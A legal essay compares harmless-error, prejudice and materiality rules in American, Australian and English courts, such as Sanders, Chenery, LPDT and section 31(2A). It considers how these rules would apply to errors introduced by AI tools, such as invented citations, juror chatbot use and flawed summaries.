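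In the closest known incident, a Georgia court halted jury selection in June 2026 in the trial of Lacy Boles, who denies murdering her husband. A prospective juror had reportedly asked ChatGPT about the case and told others who were waiting what they had learned (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). A court that catches the problem this early can start again with other candidates without having to consider prejudice.

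Several decisions about other kinds of research and technology give some idea of how judges might rule:

- In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld a chiropractor's healthcare-fraud convictions although a juror had done outside research, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026).
- A California judge declared a mistrial after a juror had analysed a damages claim in a spreadsheet on his laptop. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports that the jury had been about to award the two plaintiffs almost $1.5 million.
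- A New York judge saw no misconduct when jurors adjusted the equaliser on a media player while listening to an exhibit, in a ruling that the New York State Courts published. The judge compared it to zooming in on a surveillance video, which an appeal court had allowed because it left the evidence unaltered.

A chatbot's answer is closer to the spreadsheet than to the equaliser, because it adds analysis or facts that nobody presented in court. It may also misstate the law. The National Law Review gives the example of a juror who asks about the standard for negligence and gets a confident answer that relies on another state's law or cites an invented statute. A judge could compare such an answer with her own instructions. If the chatbot had told the juror that probable guilt is enough to convict, the mistake would resemble the faulty instruction in Sullivan. That would be so even if only one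 juror had read it, because a federal criminal verdict must be unanimous.

The harder task may be finding out what the chatbot wrote. The National Law Review notes that a court would have to identify the chatbot, the question and the answer before it could consider the effect. If the juror's account still holds the conversation, the court has a better record than the court in Remmer had of Satterly's remark. If she has deleted it, typing the question again may not produce the same answer, and the party who bears the burden of proof will probably lose. That party is the government under the ordinary presumption and the defendant in the Sixth Circuit.

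### Structural error and the reasons behind it

The other side can try to rebut a presumption of prejudice, but it gets no such chance with a structural error if the defendant objects in time. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the courtroom was too small for all the potential jurors at Kentel Weaver's murder trial, so a court officer kept everyone else out for two days of jury selection, including Weaver's mother. Weaver's lawyer did not object. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that closing a courtroom in this way is a structural error but refused a new trial. Because Weaver had raised the point years later as a complaint about his lawyer, he had to show that the closure had harmed him or made the trial fundamentally unfair. A defendant who learns of an AI error years after the trial could face the same burden, whatever category the error belongs to.

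Kennedy gave three reasons why an error may be structural, any one of which is enough, and Ritz restated them in Maund's case. The violated right may protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict, as the right to represent oneself does. The error's effects may be too hard to measure, as when a judge wrongly denies a defendant the lawyer of his choice. Or the error may always make the trial fundamentally unfair, as when a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer gets none.

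The idea that some rights protect more than accuracy fits AI decisions best when a judge has handed the decision over to a program. If the parties are entitled to a judge's own judgment, a judge who signs whatever a program produces has violated that right even if the program's answer was correct. This argument depends on a court recognising such a right. It is little help to a party whose judge thought the matter through and then cited an invented case, and no help to a party whose opponent cited one in a brief that the judge ignored.

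The difficulty of measuring the error's effects looks like a more promising argument, and the trial judge in Maund's case relied on it, but Ritz rejected it. He pointed out that courts often assess how outside information affected a jury, and that an error is not structural merely because it is unprecedented. He contrasted Maund's case with a Ninth Circuit case in which the judge had sent fourteen unplayed tapes to the jury room over the defence's objections. The appeal judges considered that an abdication of control.

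His reasoning is persuasive for invented citations, because an appeal court can see which legal point the fictitious case supported and check whether genuine cases support it. His reasoning is weaker when a clerk has drafted an entire order with a chatbot. Without the chatbot, the judge would have started from a different draft, perhaps with different issues in it, and nobody can reconstruct what she would have made of it. Courts give much the same reason for not trying to measure the effect of losing a chosen lawyer, who would have run a different trial. But some of the difficulty with AI comes from poor records, and a court could reduce it by requiring judges to keep their drafts.

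AI errors do not always make a proceeding unfair, since some are only wrong page numbers. A narrower category, such as orders that rest entirely on invented cases, comes closer to always doing so. But even such an order can reach the right result, as the one in Nimat Shahid's divorce may have. Courts classify structural errors by type, not by the facts of each case, so the argument is largely about how to define the type.

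### Williams: a vote that may not have mattered

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing hidden influence on judges in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016). As district attorney of Philadelphia in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania and refused to step aside when Williams's case reached his court. The court unanimously reinstated the death sentence and would have done so without Castille's vote.

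Justice Kennedy held that Castille's participation violated the Constitution and that the error was structural even though Castille's vote had not decided the case. Judges deliberate in private, so nobody can find out how much one judge influenced the others. Kennedy also observed that a biased judge's vote may turn out to be unnecessary because he persuaded his colleagues.

The same could be true of a fabrication. Suppose one member of a three-judge panel circulates a memo, drafted with AI, that relies on a nonexistent precedent, and all three judges then vote the same way. The vote count will not show whether the memo mattered. But Williams is only a partial guide, because it involved a judge with a personal stake in the outcome. Parties can trust a panel with no such stake to correct the mistake if somebody points it out. The memo is probably more like outside information that reaches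 one juror, which leads to a presumption of prejudice that the other side can rebut.

### Two proposals for AI errors

*Harmless AI Error*, by the law professor Aidid (2026), argues that existing doctrine will not work well for some of the errors that AI brings into criminal cases. AI works so differently from human reasoning that its mistakes are hard to anticipate or even detect. Aidid therefore proposes an "AI error threshold" based on whether the error was arbitrary. Courts would apply ordinary harmless-error analysis to some AI errors and heightened scrutiny, close to the treatment of structural error, to others. The lawyer James Mixon has gone further and proposed automatic reversal.

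Two invented examples show how the distinction might work. In one, a program transcribing a police interview leaves out the word "not" because a door slammed. Anyone can replay the recording, correct the transcript and consider whether the mistake mattered. In the other, a face-matching program identifies the defendant as the likely robber, then identifies a different man when the police run it again, without explaining either result. There is no correct result to substitute, so a court cannot easily say what the police would have done without the error.

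Arbitrariness describes how an error arose, but the reasons in Weaver mostly concern how an error affects the trial. The face match could be completely arbitrary and still irrelevant, for example if the robber was caught in the shop and the jurors never heard about the software. Aidid's line is easier to defend if people have a right not to lose their liberty on arbitrary grounds, because that interest is separate from the accuracy of the verdict. But then the arbitrary output must have played some part in the decision, so a court would still have to ask about its effect.

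Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a rebuttable presumption for civil cases in which someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. Courts would presume that the system is flawed, and its developer or vendor would have to explain how it reached its decisions. They work through the idea for disparate-impact claims, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent, and apply it to a current lawsuit over AI in hiring.

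Hiller and Sewell presume that an error occurred, while the presumption in Remmer is that an established outside contact did harm. Someone challenging a court order might need both presumptions. The justification for each is that the party with the information should have to produce it. That works well against a vendor who built the system, and it worked against a government that had sent the FBI to see the juror. On an appeal from a civil judgment, though, the burden would fall on the winning party, who may know nothing about the software that a judge's clerk used.

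### The case against special treatment

The most obvious objection to presuming harm, or reversing automatically, is the burden of retrials. Maund's trial involved three defendants and more than 260 exhibits, and witnesses would have had to testify again about events several years earlier. Retrials also put victims' families through a second trial and delay other cases. Invented citations now turn up in court filings so often that a rule covering all of them would reopen many correctly decided cases. A rule limited to fabrications in the court's own orders would reopen far fewer, at least judging by the fabrications discovered so far.

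Automatic reversal can also give a defendant a windfall. Carey had tried and failed to get the recording before the jurors. The court's mistake then put it before them without the damaging testimony that would have come with it. The judge who called the error structural still granted him a new trial, though Ritz thought the mistake had arguably helped him. A presumption of prejudice avoids this result because the government can rebut it by showing that the error helped the defendant.

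The remaining objection is that a party suffers the same harm whether a chatbot invents a precedent or a clerk misremembers one. Whether the party deserves relief should depend on whether the false rule decided the case. A special rule for AI would also make the result depend on which tool produced the mistake, which is often unknown, and would give everyone involved a reason not to admit using AI.

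Defenders of a special rule for machine errors can answer that these errors are harder to notice and can recur across many cases. That is a good reason to look harder for them, but it supports a different test of harm only when the machine has also made the error's effect harder to trace. In that case, a clerk's undisclosed notes or a bailiff's forgotten remark would justify the same treatment, because their effects are also hard to trace.

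## Shinseki v. Sanders: who must prove that an agency's error mattered

US government agencies decide who gets disability benefits, who may stay in the country and which new drugs companies may sell. Someone who challenges such a decision in court must normally show both that the agency made an error and that the error did harm. In the leading case, Shinseki v. Sanders (2009), a lower court had created a presumption of prejudice for veterans, similar to the one in Remmer, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

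### Two veterans and a defective letter

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must by law help veterans prove their claims. When a veteran applies for a benefit, the VA must tell the veteran in writing what further evidence the claim needs, which of that evidence the VA will obtain, and which the veteran must provide.

Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka explosion near his face in 1944 had later blinded him in his right eye. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Army doctors recorded near-perfect vision when he left the service in 1945, and an examination first found damage to the eye in 1948. The VA refused him benefits in 1949 and again after it reopened his claim in 1992. Several doctors thought an explosion could have caused the damage, but a VA eye specialist who had studied his service records considered an infection more likely. In its letter, the VA told Sanders what evidence he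 lacked but not who had to find it.

Patricia Simmons had lost hearing in her left ear while working near aircraft in the military. The VA accepted that her service had caused the loss but thought it too slight to compensate. She asked again in 1998, when her hearing was worse. The VA's letter described in general terms how to prove a claim but did not explain that she needed evidence that her hearing had worsened. She also said she had missed a hearing examination because she never received notice of it.

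The Veterans Court, which reviews the VA's decisions, held that failing to tell a veteran what evidence is missing has the "natural effect" of harming the claim, so Simmons won. It held that failing to say who should find the evidence has no such effect, so Sanders had to show how the omission had hurt him, and he lost. The Federal Circuit, the next court up, replaced this with a single rule that any defect in the VA's letter counted as prejudicial unless the VA could show that the veteran already knew what was missing or that the law ruled out the benefit anyway. Both veterans won under that rule.

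### Why the Supreme Court rejected the presumption

Justice Breyer's opinion for six justices in the Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) began with the statute, in which Congress told the Veterans Court to "take due account of the rule of prejudicial error". Congress had used the same words in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most court challenges to federal agencies. Breyer concluded that both statutes call for the harmless-error rule that courts ordinarily apply in civil appeals, so a case about letters to veterans also matters for other agencies.

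Breyer thought the Federal Circuit's presumption too rigid, because it would force judges to send a case back even when they had read the whole record and were sure that the error had made no difference. To win against Sanders, the VA would also have had to prove what Sanders knew, or that no helpful document existed anywhere, which it could hardly do. Finally, he thought the presumption put the burden on the wrong side. In civil cases the party attacking a judgment has to show prejudice, and the lower courts had long applied the same rule to agency decisions. Breyer explained the criminal cases, including Kotteakos, as an exception because the government wants to take away someone's liberty and must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

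Breyer described the burden as light. Often the circumstances make the harm obvious, and the challenger doesn't need to say anything more. Otherwise she must explain how the error hurt her, and she will usually be at least as well placed to do so as her opponent. The rule's fairness depends largely on that assumption.

Breyer also listed factors that bear on harm. A court may estimate how likely a different result would have been (the same-result test), but it should also bear in mind which body has the authority to reach that result. It may consider how the error is likely to affect the perceived fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. It should hesitate to generalise about a kind of error when the facts of the case may be decisive. Breyer gave the factors no weights, and they can conflict. For example, a judge who is fairly sure that a claim would have failed anyway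 may still hesitate to call the error harmless because Congress gave the decision to the agency.

Sanders lost. He had pursued his claim for six decades and never told any court what further evidence a better letter would have led him to find. The justices found Simmons's case harder. She had a long history of medical examinations, so she may have known what evidence she needed. But the VA had conceded that her service caused the hearing loss in her left ear. The loss had kept getting worse, and the examination she missed might have revealed more. The justices sent her case back to the Veterans Court to decide whether the VA should reconsider it.

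The Supreme Court did not rule on the Veterans Court's idea of a "natural effect", but Breyer accepted that judges may learn from experience which kinds of error usually do harm, provided they treat this as guidance, not a binding rule. He also left open the possibility that an error that would be harmless elsewhere might count as harmful in a veteran's case, because Congress has shown special concern for veterans and many of them have no lawyer.

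Justice Souter, dissenting with Justices Stevens and Ginsburg, would have kept the burden on the VA. He denied that there was a standard rule for Congress to adopt. For instance, an appeal court in Washington had said that challengers should not normally have to prove harm when an agency has completely failed to consult the public on a new regulation as the law requires. The VA also differs from almost every other agency because it has to help the claimant and must decide in the veteran's favour when the evidence is evenly balanced. Souter cited two cases from 2008 in which the VA had met the supposedly impossible burden. He added that the Federal Circuit's rule gave the VA a strong incentive to send proper letters.

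Breyer's approach works well for Sanders, who knew what was wrong with the letter and could have said what he would have done with a better one. Souter's incentive argument is stronger when only the agency knows how the error happened.

### Chenery: an agency's decision rests on its own reasons

An older principle makes it much harder for an agency to keep a flawed decision. In the early 1940s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was overseeing the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought shares while their plan was pending, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. It based the refusal on rules that it thought courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

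In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that earlier court decisions had not established the principle on which the SEC had based its order. The SEC's lawyers offered a different justification, but Justice Frankfurter refused to uphold the order on it. A court may judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency actually relied on, even if the agency might have made findings that would have justified the same result. Congress had given the choice to the SEC, and, in Frankfurter's words, "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment".

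Under the right-result rule, an appeal court may uphold another court's ruling for reasons that court never gave. Kevin Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* explains that it may not do this for an agency's decision. In Chenery, the SEC relied on real cases that did not support the rule it drew from them, though Ballotpedia's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* loosely describes those precedents as nonexistent. An agency order based on a fictitious case would have the same defect, because it too would rest on law that no court had made.

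The SEC reconsidered the matter and reached the same result, this time on the basis of its own experience and its governing statute. The managers challenged the new decision too, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld it.

### Calcutt: a remand that changed the reasons

Eighty years after the first Chenery case, the same principle helped Harry Calcutt, who ran Northwestern Bank in Michigan. The bank's biggest borrowers, a group of 19 family businesses, stopped repaying $38 million in loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, barred Calcutt from banking and fined him $125,000 for mishandling the loans and concealing the problems. The statute allowed this only if the bank had suffered harm, or he had benefited, "by reason of" his misconduct. The FDIC decided that his misconduct need not be the proximate cause, meaning a cause direct enough for the law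 to hold him responsible.

On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held that this was the wrong standard. It also held that Calcutt was responsible for only part of the roughly $6.4 million in losses on other loans and for none of the legal and auditing costs. It still upheld the ban and the fine because it thought the evidence was sufficient and a remand would be a useless formality.

The Supreme Court reversed the Sixth Circuit in an unsigned opinion, *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). A court need not send a case back to an agency when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency will do, as when the law requires a particular result. But the FDIC could choose whether to punish Calcutt and how severely, and it had never made that choice based on the smaller set of harms. Even the government's lawyers agreed that the Sixth Circuit should have sent the case back.

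The FDIC began its reconsideration in 2024 and imposed the same ban and fine in an order dated 16 April 2026, according to Banking Dive. Using the correct standard, it found that Calcutt had caused a $30,000 write-off, an unwarranted dividend that benefited him, and some or all of $6.443 million in loan losses. It rejected his argument that the recession was to blame. Orrick's *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026) does not list the legal and auditing costs among the harms.

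The Sixth Circuit had therefore predicted the outcome correctly, and the remand took nearly three years. But the second decision is weak evidence of what the FDIC would have done the first time without its error. By 2026 the agency had spent more than a decade on the case and defended the penalty in two courts, and few agencies would find it easy to start afresh after that. The SEC also reached the same conclusion twice, so the obvious complaint about Chenery is that it mostly leads agencies to the same decision with a better explanation.

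### Wages and White Lion: the two rules collide

Breyer did not cite Chenery in Sanders, and the Calcutt opinion does not mention prejudicial error, as the law professor Nicholas Bagley observed on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment. The two rules contradict each other when taken to extremes. Little remains of Chenery if a court may uphold any decision that the agency would have reached anyway, and harmless error hardly exists for agencies if the court must send back every decision that the law did not strictly require.

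The conflict reached the Supreme Court in a case about flavoured e-cigarettes. Two companies had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell dessert- and fruit-flavoured liquids. The FDA had told manufacturers that their marketing plans, which describe how they will keep a product away from children, would be "critical". It then refused the applications for lack of scientific evidence and, to save time, did not consider the plans. It later argued that this omission was harmless because it had read very similar plans from other companies and refused those companies too. The Fifth Circuit, the appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the argument because it read Calcutt to mean that an agency's error is harmless only if the law required the same result.

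In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), Justice Alito held for a unanimous Supreme Court that this went too far. Courts have long upheld a decision based on many findings when only one is unsound, provided the error clearly had no bearing on the decision. But Alito thought the FDA's view might go too far in the other direction. He quoted the appeals judge Henry Friendly, who wrote in 1969 that a court should generally send a decision back if it rests on a bad reason, even when there is a strong possibility that the agency would reach the same result by other reasoning. The FDA could not name a case in which the justices had excused a legal mistake because a later decision showed what the agency would have done.

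Friendly's approach is close to the effect test. A court first asks whether the flawed reason supported the agency's decision. If it did, the court usually won't uphold the decision just because it is confident the agency would reach the same result again. The FDA wanted something closer to the same-result test, with the burden of proof on the companies. Alito declined to fully answer what he called a "vexing problem" and sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit. The law professor Laura Dolbow concludes in *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the limits of the rule remain unclear.

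Lower courts therefore still have considerable freedom. According to a post on Notice & Comment, every federal appeals court upholds flawed agency decisions when it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. One way to reconcile the cases is to treat Sanders as a rule about errors in the process around a decision, such as an inadequate notice letter, and Chenery as a rule about errors in the decision's reasons. The challenger would have to show that the error affected a reason the agency relied on, and the court would then send the case back unless the remaining reasons clearly settled the outcome. This reading fits most of what Alito wrote, but no majority of the justices has adopted it.

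The remand may not produce an answer either. In July 2025 the FDA told the Fifth Circuit that it would voluntarily review the two companies' marketing plans, as Mealey's *FDA Plans Voluntary Review Of E-Liquid Products After High Court Victory* (2025) reported. If the FDA gives the companies the review it had denied them, the court will have little reason to decide whether the denial was harmless. In August 2026 the same court cancelled refusals that the FDA had sent to other manufacturers, but on a different ground. It held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that the FDA had adopted a binding rule about scientific evidence without first consulting the public.

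### When a program wrote part of the file

None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to it requires inference. Suppose a claims officer relies on a chatbot's two-page summary of a veteran's 900-page file, and the summary leaves out a clinic note linking the veteran's back pain to a fall during training.

If the refusal states that the file contains no record of an injury, the veteran can meet the burden in Sanders quite easily by pointing to the clinic note and explaining that it answers the only objection to his claim. He doesn't need to know that a chatbot was involved. But if the refusal states only that the officer considered all the evidence and found a link unlikely, the veteran cannot tell whether the officer read the note and gave it little weight or never saw it. Breyer assumed that the challenger is usually at least as well placed as the agency to explain the harm, which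 is untrue here. It was untrue of Remmer too, but he was a criminal defendant, and Breyer accepted putting the burden on the government only in criminal cases.

The veteran may not even be able to prove that the officer used the summary. Courts generally presume that officials have done their work properly. In the Wages case, the manufacturers pointed to an internal FDA memo suggesting that reviewers would reject almost any application without certain studies. The FDA replied that it had withdrawn the memo and not relied on it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. An agency could give the same answer about a chatbot's summary.

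Much then depends on which documents the agency hands over. In NicQuid, the FDA first gave the court a list of the documents behind its refusals that left out two internal memos, which it added later. According to the manufacturers' law firm, in Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, the judges then used internal memos to support their conclusion that FDA staff had no real discretion. If an agency treats a chatbot's summary as a working note and leaves it off the list, the claimant may never find out it existed. Better records would help regardless of who bears the burden of proof.

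An invented source is easier to challenge, because it appears in the decision itself. Suppose an agency refuses compensation for a lung disease and cites a study that does not exist. On a strict reading of Sanders, the claimant would have to show that the result might well have been different, and the government's lawyers could respond with genuine studies that reach the same conclusion. Under Chenery, the court cannot uphold the refusal on the basis of those studies, because the agency did not rely on them and a judge who did would be making the medical judgment that Congress gave to the agency. The court should send the case back unless the agency had other, sound reasons that clearly supported the refusal. Chenery therefore gives the claimant most of what a presumption of prejudice would, without a special rule for AI.

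A court applying Chenery judges a decision only by the reasons the agency gave, and does not normally ask how an official came to write them. If an officer copies a chatbot's invented study into a refusal, a court is likely to send it back. But the refusal may stand if a chatbot's faulty summary shaped the officer's view and the written reasons are too brief and general to show it. A claimant could argue that a chatbot's judgment, like a judge's, cannot replace the agency's, but Frankfurter's rule was about courts and agencies, so a court would have to extend it.

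Bagley wrote in SSRC's *A Small Step to a Better APA* that harmless error matters most in immigration and disability benefits cases, because the decisions are sometimes poor and a well-developed record often makes the weaknesses in the claims apparent. That reasoning fails if a program produced part of the record. If translation software turns an asylum seeker's "my cousin" into "my brother", her account will seem inconsistent with her written statement. A judge who finds her claim obviously weak from that record would be relying on the error she is challenging.

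Breyer's remark about "natural effects" offers claimants some help. If courts repeatedly saw that summaries omitting medical evidence led to wrong refusals, they could treat such omissions as probably harmful without adopting a fixed presumption. But they would first need to see many such cases, which is unlikely when agencies don't disclose their use of AI. Australian courts ask less of challengers from the start, usually requiring them to show only a realistic possibility of a different decision.

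When an agency makes a general regulation, it must invite and consider public comments, and it might use a program to sort tens of thousands of them. If the program drops an objection from a group of rural clinics, the clinics can compare their submission with the agency's published response and see that nobody answered it. They would probably still have to explain why the objection mattered, because the public had a chance to comment, unlike in the complete failure to consult that Souter mentioned. A clinic with a lawyer can meet that burden far more easily than a veteran who has only a short letter of refusal.

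## LPDT v Minister for Immigration: a realistic possibility of a different decision

As in the United States after Sanders, someone who challenges an official decision in Australia has to show that the error did harm, but she has much less to prove. She need only show that the decision could realistically have been different, even if it probably would not have been. Australian lawyers call this requirement materiality. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, introduced it in 2018, split closely over it twice, and settled it in 2024 in LPDT, the case of a man whose prospects looked very poor.

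### A cancelled visa

The man known in court as LPDT came to Australia from Vietnam in 1997 and later received a spouse visa. Between 2011 and 2017 he was sent to prison several times for offences that included drug trafficking. His last sentence was four and a half years, and in 2019 the government cancelled his visa, as the law required. An official could restore the visa if there was "another reason" to do so, but the official who considered his case refused. In 2021 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reconsidered officials' decisions afresh, also refused.

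The tribunal had to follow Direction 90, a set of ministerial instructions about what to weigh in such cases. *What If* (McDonald-Norman, 2024) describes how the tribunal misapplied three of them. One instruction lists crimes that the government and the public regard as very serious. None of LPDT's offences was on the list, but the tribunal still treated the list as strong support for calling them very serious. It drew the same conclusion from a list of crimes regarded only as serious, without any comprehensible explanation. It also found that he had reoffended after a written warning that he might lose his visa, although there was no evidence of such a warning.

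The Full Court of the Federal Court, one level below the High Court, recognised these mistakes but upheld the decision. The tribunal had found strong reasons against LPDT elsewhere and very little in his favour, so the judges saw no realistic possibility of a different result.

In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed with the lower court. They asked whether the decision "could, not would" realistically have been different. The tribunal had weighed many things together to reach one overall judgment. Each mistake affected its view of how serious the crimes were, and that view counted against restoring the visa. The judges thought that working out how the tribunal would have reasoned without the mistakes would be improper speculation. Justice Beech-Jones added that a court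 could call the mistakes harmless only by deciding for itself how serious the crimes were and how much that should count, which was the tribunal's job. The tribunal had to decide the case again.

The judges contrasted a realistic possibility with one that is "fanciful or improbable". "Improbable" is an unfortunate word, because it can describe anything with less than an even chance. Excluding all such possibilities would require showing that the decision would probably have been different, rather than merely that it could have been. The judges cannot have meant that, since they also described the threshold as neither demanding nor onerous.

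LPDT is mainly an effect test. The judges found from the tribunal's reasons that the mistakes had contributed to its conclusion, and treated that as enough to make a different decision possible. A same-result test remains as an exception. According to the passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *New Material*, a court may still uphold the decision if it can conclude that the outcome "would inevitably have been the same". Courts skip the question of materiality when the decision-maker was biased or reasonably appeared to be, or when the result itself was unreasonable.

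McDonald-Norman, a barrister, recalls a judge asking him whether a wall of ten bricks falls down if you take away one or two. He answers that it depends on how the wall was built. The tribunal in LPDT had combined all its reasons in a single judgment, so the judges could not tell what would remain without the flawed ones. Other decisions rest on two separate grounds, and an error in one may not change the outcome if the other is sound.

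### Hossain: one bad reason and one good one

Sorwar Hossain, a Bangladeshi citizen, applied for a partner visa, which had two conditions. He had to apply within 28 days of losing his previous visa, unless there were compelling reasons to excuse the delay, and he could not owe the government money unless he had arranged to repay it. The tribunal found that he met neither condition. It made a legal error on the first, because it considered whether compelling reasons existed when he applied rather than when it made its decision. It made no error on the second, because he owed money and had not arranged to repay it, though he said he intended to.

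The law required a refusal if either condition was unmet, so the debt alone required one. In *Sorwar Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the refusal. Hossain suggested that the tribunal might have given him more time to arrange repayment if it had not made the error, but the court did not think this was enough to show that the decision might have been different.

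The High Court had to fit this result into a peculiarity of Australian law, where judicial review mostly concerns jurisdictional error, an error that takes an official outside the power Parliament granted. A decision with such an error has no legal force. Three of the judges reasoned that Parliament does not ordinarily intend every breach of procedure to have such a drastic effect, so courts should read a requirement of materiality into the statute. Carey (2021), in *Presumptions upon Presumptions*, argues that the High Court never adequately justified this presumption, which weakens all the limits that courts had read into official powers.

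### SZMTA and MZAPC: who has to prove what

The High Court of Australia considered the question of proof the next year in SZMTA (2019), a set of appeals about confidential papers. One applicant, an asylum seeker from Bangladesh, said he faced violence there as an active Buddhist. The immigration department had wrongly notified the tribunal that documents on his file were confidential, and the tribunal did not tell him about the notice. One of the documents was a one-paragraph letter asking a senator to support his claim. Three of the five judges inferred that the tribunal had ignored the letter because of the notice. They held that the applicant must prove materiality as an ordinary question of fact, and that he had not done so. The tribunal had already given little weight to many similar letters, whose writers had seen none of the incidents he described, and one more could not realistically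 have changed its decision.

The other two judges, Nettle and Gordon, thought the unfairness was enough to make a decision unlawful, but that a court could then refuse a remedy if the unfairness had not deprived the applicant of any possibility of success. This approach is closer to a presumption of prejudice, though they thought the Bangladeshi man should lose under it too.

In *MZAPC v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2021), the High Court of Australia divided four to three on the burden of proof. An Indian man claimed that his uncle would kill him over a land dispute in Punjab. The department sent the tribunal a list of his convictions, with a notice that it should not disclose them. Most were for driving offences, but one was for giving a false name. The tribunal did not tell him about the notice, and the minister conceded that this was unfair.

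The majority divided the question into two parts. The applicant must first prove what the tribunal actually did, which is a matter of historical fact, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). What the tribunal could have done without the error is then a matter of "reasonable conjecture" within the limits set by those facts. The majority accepted that the man would have had a realistic possibility of success if the tribunal had used the false-name conviction to judge his honesty, but he lost because he could not prove that it had. The tribunal's reasons did not mention the convictions. The tribunal had believed that relatives once held him for ransom, and it rejected only his claim that they were still a danger to him, largely because he had lived safely in Delhi for two or three years afterwards.

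Justices Gordon and Steward would have asked the applicant to argue, from logic and common sense, how the error could have mattered. The minister would then have had to prove that it could not have mattered. Justice Edelman agreed with them about the burden but, according to AGS's *Decisions at a glance* (2021), an update from the Australian government's lawyers, he inferred that the convictions had no effect because the tribunal had not mentioned them and they were barely relevant.

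The Federal Court judge who reluctantly dismissed the Indian man's earlier appeal called the High Court's explanation of materiality "difficult to understand and apply". Later rulings made the threshold easier to meet. Bar News (2022) reports that in 2022 all six judges found that Nathanson, who was fighting the cancellation of his visa, had met it, although most of the judges below had thought he had not. The title of AUSPUBLAW's *An onus of ‘almost nothing’* (2022) reflects how light the burden had become. In LPDT the judges put aside their earlier differences and left the burden on the applicant, but added that proving the necessary facts "ought to be neither difficult nor contentious". LPDT only had to produce the tribunal's reasons. In 2025 the Federal Court allowed an appeal because unfairness over one issue could realistically have affected the tribunal's conclusion on another.

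So the burden of proof rarely decides a case when the written reasons show the error, but it can when they don't, as in MZAPC. This will often happen when an official has read an AI system's output and not mentioned it in the reasons.

### Influence that nobody admits

The Indian man also argued that the list of convictions might have influenced the tribunal subconsciously. The MZAPC majority did not think this argument belonged under materiality. They thought it odd that a person should be entitled to present arguments to the tribunal's subconscious.

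They placed the problem under the rule against bias. A court can ask whether the information was so damaging that a fair-minded observer might reasonably think it could have affected the tribunal, even subconsciously. The majority approved a Federal Court ruling that had set aside a decision on this basis. The tribunal in that case had not taken the damaging information into account, so the failure to disclose it was immaterial. But the tribunal had read the information, and that was enough for a reasonable observer to worry that it might have been affected.

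This matters because a person who succeeds on bias does not also have to prove materiality. The argument has the same basis as Remmer and Williams, where the American justices accepted that nobody could measure a hidden influence. It is narrower, though, because it depends on how prejudicial the information was, so a list of driving offences and one false name would not have been enough.

### England: from "inevitable" to "highly likely"

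English judges were once very reluctant to call an error harmless. In *John v Rees* (1969), a dispute over the suspension of a local Labour Party, Justice Megarry answered people who see no point in hearing someone whose case is hopeless. He wrote that legal history is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and of charges that looked unanswerable until somebody answered them. He also thought that people naturally resent a decision they had no chance to influence.

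In Simplex, a 1988 planning case, the Court of Appeal held that a judge could refuse a remedy only if the result would inevitably have been the same. The claimant did not need to show that it would probably have been different. The government came to think this too generous to claimants. Wallace, in *What difference does ‘no substantial difference’ make*, recalls that Chris Grayling, then the minister responsible for the courts, wrote in the Daily Mail in 2013 that judicial review was not "a promotional tool for countless left-wing campaigners".

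The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* changed the rule by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. A judge who finds it "highly likely" that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the error must now normally refuse a remedy, whereas Simplex left the judge a choice. The same test applies when a judge decides whether to let the claim go ahead.

Judges don't put numbers on these tests, but an example with numbers makes the differences clearer. Suppose that a hundred careful tribunals decided LPDT's case without the mistakes, and fifteen of them restored his visa. He would win in Australia, because fifteen in a hundred is a realistic possibility. He would also win under the Simplex rule, because the refusal was not inevitable. He could easily lose under section 31(2A), since a judge might well find refusal highly likely if eighty-five in a hundred tribunals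 would refuse. Section 31(2A) can therefore leave a claimant who could have succeeded, but probably would not have, with a finding that the decision was unlawful and no remedy.

### How judges use section 31(2A)

*Making a difference* (Green and Rowlands, 2026) discusses six recent rulings. Judges relied on the section to refuse a remedy in three of them, and the Court of Appeal overturned its use in two others. The remaining case failed because the claimants had not made their complaint clear enough for the government to gather its evidence. Two barristers chose these cases for a talk, so the count can't be used to estimate the overall rate. But the cases show that judges are prepared to use the section and that the Court of Appeal checks how they do so.

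Rosalind Bradbury challenged planning permission for two developments at a farm in the Brecon Beacons, a national park in Wales, and lost. Conservation rules required the planning committee to consider an assessment of the effect on the River Wye before approving the plans, but the committee approved them unanimously without seeing the assessments, which were still in draft. The trial judge accepted that this broke the rules but said that "a modicum of reality needs to enter this discourse". The finished assessments concluded that certain conditions would protect the river, and the committee had already imposed materially identical ones. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2025 that the breach had made no difference.

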